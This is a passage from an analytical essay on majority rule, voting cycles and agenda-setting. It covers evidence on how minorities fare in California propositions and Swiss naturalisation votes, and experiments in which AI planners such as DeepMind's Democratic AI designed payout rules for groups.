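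The order of votes can therefore decide the result. Voters on the street would reject K by 4 to 1 in a direct vote against the status quo. But the owner of the business can get K in two votes, if no further vote follows. The owner first proposes M, which passes by 3 to 2, and then proposes replacing M with K, which also passes by 3 to 2.

The status quo is also in the cycle because it beats K, K beats M, M beats P, and P beats the status quo. Yet nobody prefers the status quo to P. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) shows that such a cycle can include even options that everyone likes less than some alternative.

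Dividing a fixed sum of money always produces this problem. Earlier, K with generous payments gave the households (8, 1, 1, 1, 1). The second, third and fourth households can outvote that division with (0, 4, 4, 4, 0), which has the same total of 12. Any other division can also be outvoted, because someone can propose taking one household's share and splitting it among the other four, and the proposal will pass 4 to 1.

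Suppose the options are points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as combinations of tax rates, and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a series of majority votes can then lead from any point to any other, unless the voters' ideals balance almost perfectly around a centre. Someone who controls the proposals and knows how people will vote can therefore reach whatever outcome they like.

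The outcome can even be worse for everyone. On the street, three votes are enough:

| Proposal | Gains of households 1 to 5 | Vote against the previous division |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | – |
| 1 | 0, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3 to 2 |
| 2 | 0.2, 5.9, 0, 0, 5.9 | 3 to 2 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 to 2 |

Each proposal wins a majority, but by the end every household has less than it started with and the total has fallen from 12 to 2.5. An AI system that repeatedly polls people on a new rule against the current one is in the agenda-setter's position, even if nobody intended this. Anyone who tracked only the number of votes won would miss the decline.

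Voters who look ahead might refuse the first step, and real institutions limit who can propose what. If voters are choosing only a single tax rate, and everyone prefers rates closer to their ideal, the median voter's ideal beats every other rate and there is no cycle. Grofman called it "dead wrong" to conclude from results about unstable majorities that courts must correct elected legislatures' choices. Pivato's result also suggests that there will often be a clear winner when a large, varied population chooses from a short list. The risk is greatest when an optimiser can adjust many details of a rule and direct its benefits to particular people.

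### What an optimiser might maximise as "approval"

May's theorem covers only two options. Hansen quotes Kenneth Arrow's observation that with more options, many procedures satisfy May's conditions, including counting first choices and adding up rankings. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2004) extends the theorem to counting first choices when the voting rule uses only limited information about preferences. A designer who wants "the rule with the most approval" therefore has to specify what counts as approval.

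Suppose twenty residents consider four rules. The table shows what each resident would gain compared with the status quo.

| Rule | Gain for each of 8 residents | Gain for each of 7 | Gain for each of 5 | First choices | Residents who don't lose | Other rules it beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −4 | −2 | 8 | 8 | C |
| B | −1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 12 | A, C, D |
| C | −5 | 6 | −3 | 7 | 7 | none |
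| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | A, C |

If everyone votes for their favourite and the optimiser maximises vote share, it chooses A, which makes twelve of the twenty residents worse off. If it maximises the number of residents who find a rule acceptable, meaning they don't lose from it, it chooses D, which is nobody's favourite. If it looks for a rule that beats each rival in a head-to-head vote, which voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, it chooses B.

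If the target is only to beat one rival, the result depends on which rival is chosen. A, B and D all beat C by 13 to 7, so an optimiser that compares candidates only with C scores A as highly as B and D. Developers use this kind of measure when they report how often people prefer a language model's answers to those of one reference model, and a high score may mean only that the reference model is weak.

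The meaning of "acceptable" matters as much. If residents accept only rules that gain them at least 2, B has twelve supporters and D has none. Requiring a rule to beat every rival avoids setting such a threshold, but no rule passes that test on the street of five households. Miller describes a fallback that counts how many rivals each option beats. With the status quo included, M and P tie with two wins each, so the rule that destroys value scores the same as the one that hurts nobody.

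A designer can ask who approves as well as how many. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, describes how Community Notes chooses which corrections to display on social media posts. A statistical model estimates how much of each rating comes from shared political views and how much from the quality of the note. A note appears only if its estimated quality is high enough, so support from one large political group isn't sufficient.

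### Buying votes cheaply and changing minds

Once a proposed rule has majority approval, an optimiser with that target gains nothing by pleasing more people. In 1962 the political scientist William Riker argued that winning coalitions tend to be just large enough to win, because every extra member would take a share of the proceeds.

Suppose a new depot would harm the five households by 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. Compensating everybody would cost 23, but winning the votes of the three least harmed costs only slightly more than 6 and secures a majority. An optimiser that minimises the cost of approval will pay those three and give the other two nothing. If it can also levy taxes, it can charge those two about 3 each to fund the compensation, which raises their losses to about 11 and 12, and the depot still passes by 3 votes to 2.

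An optimiser that maximised vote share instead would also seek the votes of the fourth and fifth households, but only if it had money left. It would get to them last because they have the most to lose.

Votes also depend on what people believe a rule will do to them. To pass K, its owner needs two of the four neighbours to change their minds. Paying them costs slightly more than 4. If a misleadingly low noise forecast costs 1 and convinces two of them, an optimiser that counts votes and minimises costs will choose the forecast, even without any intention to deceive. A system that tries a thousand descriptions of the same rule and keeps the most popular will tend to select wording that makes the benefits obvious and the drawbacks hard to notice.

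Approval that a system infers from behaviour has a similar weakness. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a smart pantry that detects someone eating crisps whenever they are available and infers that the person wants them. Polling people after a year under a rule would reveal some hidden losses. It would still miss people who had moved away because of the rule, and losses that people never connected with it.

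### Do losers get their turn?

Defenders of majority rule reply that it should be judged over many votes rather than a single one. Alexis de Tocqueville, whom Waldron quotes, thought Americans had a personal interest in obeying the law because those in the minority might later be in the majority. Robert Dahl described democracy as government by shifting coalitions of minorities, with no one minority able to win alone.

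Cycles help the losers by giving each of them a chance to break up the winning coalition. After the vote for (0, 4, 4, 4, 0), the two households with nothing can offer the second household a better deal, such as (3.5, 5, 0, 0, 3.5), and win by 3 to 2. The same instability gives an agenda-setter power.

Combining decisions lets people act on how much they care. Suppose the street votes on M and also on a mirror image of it, with gains of (−5, −5, 2, 2, 2). Each passes by 3 to 2 on its own. Together they leave four households worse off by 3 each, and only the third household gains. The first two households can therefore agree with the last two that each pair will vote against the rule that hurts the other pair, and both rules fail by 4 to 1. Macías argues in *Democracy beyond majoritarianism* that voters can't show how strongly they feel in a single ballot but can in a series of linked ones.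 This is one idea behind schemes that let people save votes for the issues they care about most.

Trading votes can also create rules like M. Suppose repaving a driveway is worth 8 to its owner and costs 10, which the five households share equally. A proposal to repave one driveway fails by 4 votes to 1. But if three owners agree to vote for each other's projects, all three pass. Each of the three owners gains 2, each of the other two households loses 6, and the five households together lose 6. Whether trading helps depends on whether the people who would bear the costs are part of the deal.

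The prospect of future votes may also restrain a majority. Suppose the households propose no rules like M as long as nobody breaks the agreement, but pass one at every opportunity after a breach. A household that expects to be in the majority 60% of the time gains 2 from the first breach and then loses an average of 0.8 per decision, so it does better by keeping the agreement if it expects more than two and a half further decisions on average. A household that expects to be in the majority more than five times in seven gains on average even if the households pass such rules indefinitely, so future votes give it no reason to hold back.

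The protection therefore holds only if people are on different sides on different issues, they expect to keep dealing with each other, and no single loss is so large that later wins can't make up for it. Even without a fixed minority, wins can be very uneven. Miller gives an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in which five people vote on three issues. Two of them are in the majority every time, while the other three, a majority of the group, each lose on two of the three issues.

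Field evidence on minorities shows how often these conditions hold among human voters. Even where they hold, an AI system that predicts votes and imposes the winning rule removes much of the protection, because the losers cannot make a counter-offer. They could if the system accepted amendments from them or combined several decisions into a single vote. If it only counts predicted supporters, two households that lose today will keep losing unless their neighbours' preferences change.

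## How minorities have fared when majorities decide

Political scientists have studied how often minorities are outvoted in real electorates and what they lose. Their studies cover minorities that lose some votes and win others, minorities that lose every time, and minorities that lose on something as basic as the right to settle in the country where they live.

### Winning and losing in California

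Californians vote directly on many proposed laws, called ballot propositions. *Minorities and Direct Legislation* (Hajnal, Gerber and Louch, 2002) pooled 17 exit polls from 1978 to 2000, covering 51 propositions and about 195,000 individual votes. It estimated each group's chance of being on the winning side, comparing voters of similar age, income, education, region, ideology and party.

| Propositions | White | Black | Asian American | Latino |
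|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| On the issues minorities called most important | 59% | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Directly targeting minorities | 71% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

White voters made up about 68% of the electorate, enough to outvote everyone else, but they rarely voted as a bloc. On the average proposition, only 61% of them voted the same way, and their support tended to rise and fall with that of the other groups. The average gap between white and black support was 13 percentage points, half the gap between liberals and conservatives.

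These figures describe people who lose sometimes, and on the whole they support the defenders of majority rule. But a win rate above one half is weak evidence that a group fares well, because a group whose members all voted by coin toss would win half the time. The average voter does better than that, since more than half of voters are on the winning side of each vote. If propositions typically win or lose by 60 to 40, the average voter wins 60% of the time. Before adjusting for income, party and other factors, Hajnal and colleagues found that whites won 61% of the time and each of the three minority groups 56%.

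The averages also count every proposition equally. Suppose a Latino voter votes on 100 propositions, and wins 60% of the 95 ordinary ones and 40% of the five that target Latinos. The overall win rate is 59%. If each targeted proposition matters twenty times as much to this voter as an ordinary one, the win rate weighted by importance is slightly below 50%.

A group average can't show whether the same people keep losing. A 59% win rate among Latino voters could mean that each of them wins 59% of the time, or that 59% of them always win and the rest never do. Exit polls survey different people at each election, so they can't show which is true.

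Moore and Ravishankar later found a somewhat larger disadvantage. In *Who Loses in Direct Democracy?* (2012), they estimated that minority voters in California were 2 to 5 percentage points less likely to win than otherwise similar white voters, though still far from always losing. The difference remained when they excluded measures that targeted racial groups, because minority voters also lost more often on housing, health, taxes and transport.

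### Voters whose candidates all lose

African Americans have fared much worse in elections for office. Hajnal (2009), in *Who Loses in American Democracy?*, used national exit polls and a sample of mayoral elections to count how many voters in each group had backed a losing candidate. Good Authority's *African American Voters as Superlosers* (2009) reports his figures for "superlosers", people who voted for losing candidates for president, Congress and governor in the same year. Among African Americans, 41% were superlosers, compared with 14% of Asian Americans, 9% of whites and 4% of Latinos.

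If every voter had an even and independent chance of losing each of three contests, one in eight would lose all three. Real contests aren't independent because many people vote for the same party each time, so a bad year for Democrats produces many Democrats who lose all three. Party voting explains only part of the gap between African Americans and other groups. Among Democrats as a whole, 24% lost all three, and a wide gap remained after Hajnal took party and ideology into account. He points to winner-take-all elections, the tendency of black voters to vote alike, and an unusually sharp divide between black and white voters. African Americans did best in House elections, probably because some district boundaries gave them a local majority.

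Of the American studies, this one comes closest to measuring people who always lose. But it covers one year at a time, so it doesn't show how many people lose for decades. It also counts candidates rather than policies, and a winning candidate may do much of what the losing voters wanted.

Hajnal later compared what Americans wanted the federal government to spend money on with what it went on to do over four decades. Black voters were 5 percent more likely than whites to have the government ignore their preferences, according to Christine Clark of the University of California, San Diego. This was the largest gap between any groups he compared, but it is much smaller than the gap in election results, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. The most likely reason is that black and white Americans vote for different parties but want many of the same things from the budget.

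### Measures aimed at a minority

The evidence is most troubling for votes on a minority's own rights. Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote*, collected more than three decades of American ballot measures on school desegregation, housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three quarters of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums. Most proposals for change fail at the ballot box, which usually protects people who would lose from them, but the minorities in Gamble's sample mostly lacked that protection.

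Hajnal and colleagues argue that studies like Gamble's give a skewed picture of direct democracy because they look at a few measures that directly target minorities. They note that only eight of California's 128 initiatives and referendums since 1970 did this. In 1998 Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied to Gamble that minorities do better in larger electorates. James Madison had predicted this in the 1780s because he thought a large population contains too many interests for one of them to dominate.

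The first objection is a good one if the question is how minorities do on the whole, but votes on civil rights are the right sample for studying what happens when their basic interests are at stake. A more serious weakness is that campaigners choose what to put on the ballot. If they promote restrictions only where polls predict success, a high pass rate partly reflects their skill in choosing.

Hajnal and colleagues' own figures on targeted measures are consistent with Gamble's. In 1994 Californians passed Proposition 187, which denied most public services to illegal immigrants, who could not vote. It had the support of 63% of white voters and 23% of Latino voters. Proposition 209, which ended affirmative action in public education, hiring and contracting, had the support of 59% of white voters and about a quarter of black and Latino voters.

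A majority can also hurt a minority by rejecting change. In 1946 Californians voted more than two to one against a proposition to ban discrimination in employment. Workers whom employers turned away because of their race were still harmed, but the vote made nobody worse off than under the status quo, so a count of new restrictions would not include it.

Majorities can change their minds about minority rights. Many US states voted to ban same-sex marriage in 2004, but voters in Washington, Maine and Maryland approved it in 2012, as The Monkey Cage's *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* (2013) notes. The article warns that a campaign may stigmatise a minority whatever the result. Donovan's *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities* examines the same question using repeated interviews with the same people around the 2004 votes. If campaigns do have this effect,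 a minority can be worse off even after winning the vote.

In the most recent large study, *Tyranny of the Majority?*, Krämling (2024) analysed over 500 referendums held in Europe between 1990 and 2015. Proposals that favoured oppressed groups outnumbered proposals against them, and outcomes that favoured these groups also outnumbered outcomes against them. She found a greater risk for gay and transgender people, poor people and foreign nationals. Oppressed groups did better when votes were binding and when no minimum turnout or level of approval was required.

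The Swiss evidence also varies by group. Vatter and Danaci (2010) concluded that Swiss popular votes neither consistently harm nor consistently protect minorities, because the result depends on how well integrated a minority is and whether voters see it as an outgroup. Swissinfo's *Swiss direct democracy found to better reflect what citizens want* cites the 2009 vote to ban minarets, the standard example of a vote against a minority. *Who supports minority rights in popular votes?* (Vatter, Stadelmann-Steffen and Danaci, 2014) examined 39 Swiss votes on minority rights and found that educated voters were more supportive than others, especially of extending the rights of little-known cultural minorities, but that education made no difference when the proposal was to take rights away.

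### Swiss votes on individual immigrants

All these studies count wins and losses, but they don't show how the same minorities would have fared if someone other than the voters had decided. Switzerland provides that comparison because its courts forced hundreds of towns to change who decided.

An immigrant who wanted Swiss citizenship had to live in the country for at least 12 years and then apply to the local municipality. In the early 1990s about four fifths of municipalities put each application to a popular vote, usually by a show of hands at a citizens' assembly. A few held secret ballots and gave voters a leaflet describing each applicant. In 2003 the Federal Court ruled the secret ballots unconstitutional, because rejected applicants have a right to appeal and voters in a secret ballot give no reasons that an applicant could challenge. After further rulings and new cantonal laws, about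 600 municipalities had to hand the decision to their elected councils.

Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, followed about 1,400 Swiss municipalities from 1991 to 2009. When residents voted on citizenship applications, about 2% of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. Letting elected councils decide instead raised this rate by 1.2 percentage points, or about 60% (95% confidence interval 44% to 79%). Hainmueller and Hangartner calculate that without the switch, about 12,000 fewer people would have become citizens over five years.

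The comparison leaves unusually little room for other explanations. Towns didn't choose when to switch, and those that later switched showed no unusual trend in the five years before. There was no jump around the time of the rulings in towns that kept popular votes, or in the separate route to citizenship for people married to Swiss citizens, which the federal government decides. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so the first people to benefit had applied without knowing that a council would decide.

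*A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) reanalysed the data with newer methods. The usual method can give a misleading average when an effect grows over time, so the reanalysis predicted how many people each town would have naturalised had it not switched. This raised the estimate from 1.34 to 1.77 percentage points. The same method showed no significant effect in the three years before the switch, when there should be none.

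The naturalisation rate can rise because more people apply, as well as because a larger share are approved. Hainmueller and Hangartner summarise the increase as about 50% in the first year and more than 100% in later years. Some of the later increase may come from immigrants who applied because their chances had improved, so the first-year figure is a better guide to how voters had treated applicants. If councils decided the same number of applications as voters had, and approved 50% more of them, voters can't have been approving more than two thirds.

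Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained most, while those from southern Europe gained little or nothing. The effect was large in towns where many people voted for the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party and close to zero where few did.

Hainmueller and Hangartner (2011) had already shown that country of origin influenced the secret ballots more than any other characteristic of an applicant, including language skills and integration. The share of "no" votes was about 40% higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer parts of Europe. Under majority rule, a difference of that size is enough to deny some people citizenship altogether. For example, an applicant who would otherwise have faced 38% "no" votes faces 53% and is rejected.

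In a 2008 poll, 88% of Swiss voters said that naturalisation decisions should not discriminate by country of origin, according to Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013). That year, a majority also rejected a constitutional amendment that would have allowed popular votes on naturalisation again. Voters who accept a fair principle, and even vote for it, may still break it when they judge one person at a time. An AI system that learned only from their votes on individual applicants would learn their bias without learning the principle they accept.

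These votes belong to the third situation. Citizenship brings the right to vote and to stay permanently. Applicants also had no way to get their turn, because they could not vote and so had nothing to trade for their neighbours' support. A few extra votes would not have been enough for most of them to win.

### Why councils approved more people

Hainmueller and Hangartner think the main reason is that councillors must justify a rejection and may have to defend it in court, while voters are not accountable to anyone. Of the municipal officials they interviewed, 37 discussed causes, and 25 of those said the duty to give reasons played a major role. One official recalled assemblies rejecting people on the grounds that "this is a Yugo and we don't like him".

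A rival explanation is that councillors are more tolerant than voters. Hainmueller and Hangartner reply that greater tolerance should have helped all groups about equally, in all towns, whereas the gains went to the least popular applicants in the most hostile places. But greater tolerance could also have helped some groups more than others. If nearly all German applicants were already succeeding, tolerant councillors could hardly raise their success rate, but they could raise it a great deal for Turkish applicants.

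Appeals provide better evidence for the legal explanation, that councillors worry about courts and voters don't. In towns where councils decided, the naturalisation rate was about 2.4 percentage points higher after a year with many successful appeals than after a year with few. Where voters decided, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. This pattern fits the explanation, but the second figure comes from only 35 municipalities, and the gap between the two estimates is about as large as its statistical uncertainty. The legal explanation is probably right, though the study's evidence for the effect of the switch is much stronger than its evidence for the reason.

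It is also unclear how far the result extends to general laws. Hainmueller and Hangartner expect popular votes on whole groups to be harsher, because people tend to judge individuals more kindly than the groups they belong to. They add that surveys rank the Swiss among the least anti-immigrant populations. But a legislature passing a general law doesn't have to justify it to each person it affects, so the councils' advantage might instead shrink.

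Legislatures have not reliably protected minorities. The economist John Matsusaka, whom Hainmueller and Hangartner quote, pointed out in 2005 that legislatures passed almost all the laws that segregated the American South, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Courts also have a mixed record. They blocked most of Proposition 187, but the US Supreme Court upheld segregation in 1896 and the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944. The Swiss study doesn't contradict this, because its councils, unlike the legislatures of the segregated South, worked under a rule against discrimination that a court was willing to enforce.

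### Majorities in the laboratory

Field studies can't easily separate prejudice from self-interest, but laboratory researchers can assign people to a majority at random and measure how much that majority takes from the minority.

In the simplest such game, five people divide a sum of money by majority vote. A randomly chosen player proposes a division. If three players accept, it stands, and otherwise a new proposer is drawn. Suppose everyone is selfish and delay doesn't reduce the money's value. Each player can expect a fifth on average if the vote fails, so the proposer needs to offer a fifth to only two others. The proposer keeps three fifths, and the last two players get nothing.

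Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer (2003) tested a version of this game in *Bargaining in Legislatures*. Proposers took more than their partners did, but the winners' shares were much more equal than the theory predicts. When players had to accept or reject a proposal without amending it, they often formed the smallest coalition that could win. When they could amend it first, they spread the money more evenly but took longer to agree. Proposers were therefore generous mainly to the people whose votes they needed. Their motive may not have been fairness, since a partner who felt insulted could vote no, while an excluded player's vote made no difference.

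Other experiments assign players high or low incomes and let them vote on redistribution. In *A Little Fairness May Induce a Lot of Redistribution in Democracy* (2006), Jean-Robert Tyran and Rupert Sausgruber predicted the results of one such experiment far better by assuming that some voters dislike inequality than by assuming that all are selfish.

A dislike of inequality restrains a majority only when the minority is worse off than the majority. Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran (2012) compared rich and poor majorities in *Inequality Aversion and Voting on Redistribution*. When the rich were in the majority, fair-minded rich voters could join the poor and pass a transfer that cost the rich money. When the poor were in the majority, the results looked as if everyone had voted selfishly. Poor voters had reason to take from the rich whether they were self-interested or disliked inequality.

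Voting rules that link decisions can also help people who would otherwise lose every time. Alessandra Casella, Thomas Palfrey and Raymond Riezman (2008) tested this directly in *Minorities and Storable Votes* by letting players save votes from one decision and use them on another. The minority then won occasionally, mostly when it cared a lot and the majority cared little, and the group's total earnings fell only slightly or rose.

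Players in these games risk only a modest payment, so none of the games can reproduce the loss of something basic. The majorities also have no history with the people they outvote. The experiments are probably a fair guide to how people divide money among strangers, but a poor guide to how a Swiss village treats its Turkish applicants.

### Whether losers were compensated in other ways

A person who loses a vote might still do well overall, through wins on other issues or through payments. None of the vote counts measures this. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years and estimate how much each decision affected their welfare, not just their finances. They would also need to record whether payments were made, because they may never arrive, as happened to most workers who lost their jobs to imports.

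Even a positive balance would not show that majority rule had served someone well, because another procedure might have served them better. The Swiss study compares procedures for only one decision, while Hajnal's work on federal spending covers many decisions without comparing procedures.

*The Effect of Citizenship on the Long-Term Earnings of Marginalized Immigrants* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Dalston Ward, 2019) compared immigrants whose applications for Swiss citizenship narrowly won a referendum with similar applicants who narrowly lost. The winners earned about $5,000 a year more over the following 15 years, and the gain was concentrated among the more marginalised groups. The lasting gap suggests that the losers did not find other ways to catch up at work.

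Earnings are only part of what rejected applicants gained or lost. They may have benefited from local tax cuts or better schools that the same voters approved, but neighbours who were already citizens would have benefited too. To find compensation in Kaldor and Hicks's sense, researchers would have to look for something that the losers received and the winners did not. They would also have to trace people who left the town or the country after losing, because exit polls and later municipal records would not include them.

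## Experiments in which AI systems designed the rules

Since about 2020, researchers have trained AI systems to write rules for small groups, usually people or simulated people playing a game for money. Different researchers have trained them to maximise votes, total earnings or a formula that rewards equality. The experiments show how these targets affect people in a minority, and how much the effect depends on whether the minority can do anything about it.

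### One rich player and three poorer ones

The best-known experiment comes from the AI company DeepMind. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four people play an investment game online. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received 2, 4, 6 or 8 each, though in some groups all four received 10. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it among the four players according to a rule.

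The researchers used three rules as baselines:

- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone receives an equal share of the fund.
- **Libertarian:** everyone receives 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** shares depend on the fraction of their own coins that people put in, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as one who gives 10 out of 10.

All three belong to one family. Write cᵢ for player i's contribution, ρᵢ for that contribution as a fraction of the player's coins, and c₋ᵢ and ρ₋ᵢ for the averages among the other three players. C is the sum of all four contributions and P the sum of all four fractions. Player i's payout is then

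yᵢ = v·Rᵢ + (1 − v)·Aᵢ, where

Aᵢ = 1.6 × [w·cᵢ + (1 − w)·c₋ᵢ] and Rᵢ = 1.6 × (C/P) × [w·ρᵢ + (1 − w)·ρ₋ᵢ].

The number w sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution, and v sets how much contributions are measured relative to what each player had available. The libertarian rule has w = 1 and v = 0, and the liberal egalitarian rule has w = 1 and v = 1. With w = ¼, everyone receives the same payout.

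Suppose the poorer players have 4 coins each and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows from 22 coins to 35.2.

| | Rich player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No fund | 10 | 4 |
| Libertarian rule | 16 | 6.4 |
| Either egalitarian rule | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The libertarian rule is a Pareto improvement on having no fund. An egalitarian rule beats it by three votes to one and produces the same total, but leaves the rich player 1.2 coins worse off than with no fund at all. (With full contributions, an equal split benefits the rich player only if the others have more than 5 coins each.)

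In practice people don't contribute everything, and how much they contribute depends on the rule. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. They rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat. According to *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a libertarian rule loses the votes of the poorer majority, while an egalitarian one gives the rich player less reason to contribute the coins the majority would like to share.

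### Training a planner on votes

Koster and colleagues wanted an AI planner to find the rule that people would vote for. Training it on live players would have taken too long, so they used data from several thousand earlier players to train virtual players, neural networks that imitated how people contribute. Pilot games had shown that people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they started with, so each virtual player was more likely to vote for whichever of two rules gave it the higher relative payout.

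The planner, another neural network, took as input each player's coins and contributions in the current round and set the share of the fund each would receive. The researchers trained it over 10,000 updates to win as many virtual votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among rules from the family above.

Two features of this score gave the planner more reason to benefit minorities than a bare majority target would have. The score counted votes instead of victories, so the planner still gained from a fourth vote after it had three. A virtual player's chance of voting for a rule also rose with the player's payout, so the score partly reflected the size of gains, which a real ballot doesn't record.

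The score also favoured poorer players because it divided payouts by starting coins, which made an extra coin worth five times as much to a virtual player with 2 coins as to one with 10. When the vote is close, maximising expected votes is therefore almost the same as maximising a sum of gains using distributional weights with η = 1. That weighting came from how people had voted in the pilot games, not from a moral position.

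The resulting rule was roughly liberal egalitarian, in that it paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. But it was harsher on free riders, returning almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half.

### How people voted

New groups played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under one of the baselines, in random order, and then voted on which to play again.

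| Opponent | Votes for the planner's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |

The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) lists the votes separately for each distribution of coins. For the liberal egalitarian comparison, these counts add up to 1,768 votes, which would make the share for the planner's rule 53.8%, still a majority.

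The AI-designed rule did not win in every condition. When all players had 10 coins, 64.5% preferred it to the liberal egalitarian rule, but when the poorer players had only 2, 43.5% did. The virtual players had given it 51.3% of their votes in the second condition, so an AI system that imposed the rule with more predicted votes, without holding an election, would probably have imposed the less popular one.

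Koster and colleagues show the votes of rich and poorer players separately only in a bar chart, and little can be inferred from the overall shares about how rich players voted. The three poorer players cast three quarters of the votes, so an overall share of 60.8% for the planner's rule could in principle mean that 81% of them supported it and no rich player did. In a questionnaire after the vote, the best predictor of someone's choice was which rule they thought would make them personally better off.

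Koster and colleagues call the vote a majoritarian election, but a rule's share of the votes only set the probability that the group would play it again. A rule with three votes out of four had a 75% chance. They used this lottery, which Ben Saunders defended as a rival to majority rule, because it leaves people no reason to vote strategically. The rich player's vote therefore always shifted the probability by 25 percentage points, however the other three voted.

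The planner did better than human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour, let them divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In groups where the poorer players had 4 coins each, 62.4% of voters preferred the planner's rule. The referees responded less to contributions than the planner did, and in particular gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

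### What protected the rich player

In another experiment, Koster and colleagues trained a second planner with simulated players that, instead of imitating people, adjusted their contributions step by step to raise their own immediate return. They voted by the same formula as before. When players had unequal numbers of coins, this planner paid out mainly to the three poorer players rather than the rich one. Presumably the simulated rich players kept contributing long enough to make this worthwhile.

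Unlike the simulated players used to train the AI planner, real players soon stopped contributing under its rule. Everyone earned less as a result, including the poorer players whose votes the planner was trained to win. Of 736 people who tried both this rule and one trained on imitations of people, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules did about equally well.

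This is encouraging, since a planner that maximised votes learned to protect a player who could never outvote the others. But the majority needed the rich player's contribution. Suppose again that the poorer players have 4 coins each. If everyone contributes everything and the rule gives the rich player nothing, each of the others receives 11.7 coins. The rich player will then prefer to keep the 10 coins, the fund shrinks to 19.2, and each of the others receives only 6.4. If the rule instead pays the rich player just over 10 for contributing everything, the others receive almost 8.4 each. The majority receives more when the rule compensates the rich player, so compensation also helps to win the majority's votes.

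Now suppose one player has 2 coins and the other three have 10 each. If the majority shuts the poor player out, each of its members receives 16. If it pays the poor player 2 for contributing 2, each receives 16.4. The poor player's cooperation is worth only 0.4 coins to each of the others, so a planner has much less reason to secure it. The experiments didn't include a group like this, because the minority player was always the richest.

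Many real minorities have even less leverage. The two households that pay for rule M on the street can't refuse the tax, and rejected applicants for Swiss citizenship had nothing to withhold that would have changed their neighbours' votes.

Koster and colleagues warn that their method may inherit from democracy "a tendency to enfranchise the many at the expense of the few". They think the danger is smaller in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in most real income distributions. That is a reason to worry less about the poor, but it doesn't protect the minority. The second planner showed how readily a vote-maximiser will neglect a minority when its model of people is wrong. They suggest adding protections to the objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments, though they concede in the preprint that there are "no straightforward solutions".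 They also reject AI government and want elected people to decide whether to adopt any rule that an AI system proposes.

### Maximising total earnings

In a later experiment, the target was money instead of votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), four players share a pool of 200 units. Each round, a planner offers them part of the pool. Each player keeps some of the offer as earnings and returns the rest. The returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200. If everyone keeps 29% of what they receive, the pool lasts indefinitely. Anyone who keeps more gains at the others' expense, and if everyone keeps more, the pool runs out.

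The researchers trained the planner, again on virtual players, to maximise the total that all four players kept over 40 rounds. They compared it with two simple rules and an even mixture of them. The first rule divides the pool equally. The second divides it in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, so a player who returns nothing once receives nothing in any later round.

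| | Equal rule | Mixture | Proportional rule | AI planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total earnings | lowest | low | best of the three baselines | about 150% above the proportional rule |
| Inequality of earnings (Gini coefficient) | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | just under 0.4 | just over 0.2 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and rises with inequality. It was lowest under the equal rule and the mixture partly because the pool usually collapsed and everyone earned little. Under the proportional rule, 60% of the games lasted all 40 rounds with at least one active player, but none lasted that long with all four active. Often a single player kept the pool going.

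The planner also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was full and more strictly when the pool was low. In the games that lasted to the end, higher total earnings went with less inequality, although nobody had trained the planner to value equality.

Of the targets in these experiments, total earnings is the closest to the compensation test. A coin counts the same whoever keeps it, so switching to a rule with a larger total passes Kaldor's test, whether or not anyone pays the losers. But the test only accepts or rejects a change from some status quo, whereas a total ranks all the rules without cycles. A total in coins also avoids the bias of willingness to pay, because players start with nothing and the planner doesn't ask how much each would pay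 for an outcome.

In the common-pool game, the division of the total affects its later size, because what people receive in one round determines what they can and will return in the next. Kaldor treated size and division as separate questions, but a planner that maximized only the total had to take the division into account. As in the investment game, this protected the players because each of them could help to refill the pool. The same target would not lead a planner to bring back a player who could never return anything.

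### A simpler rule that people liked better

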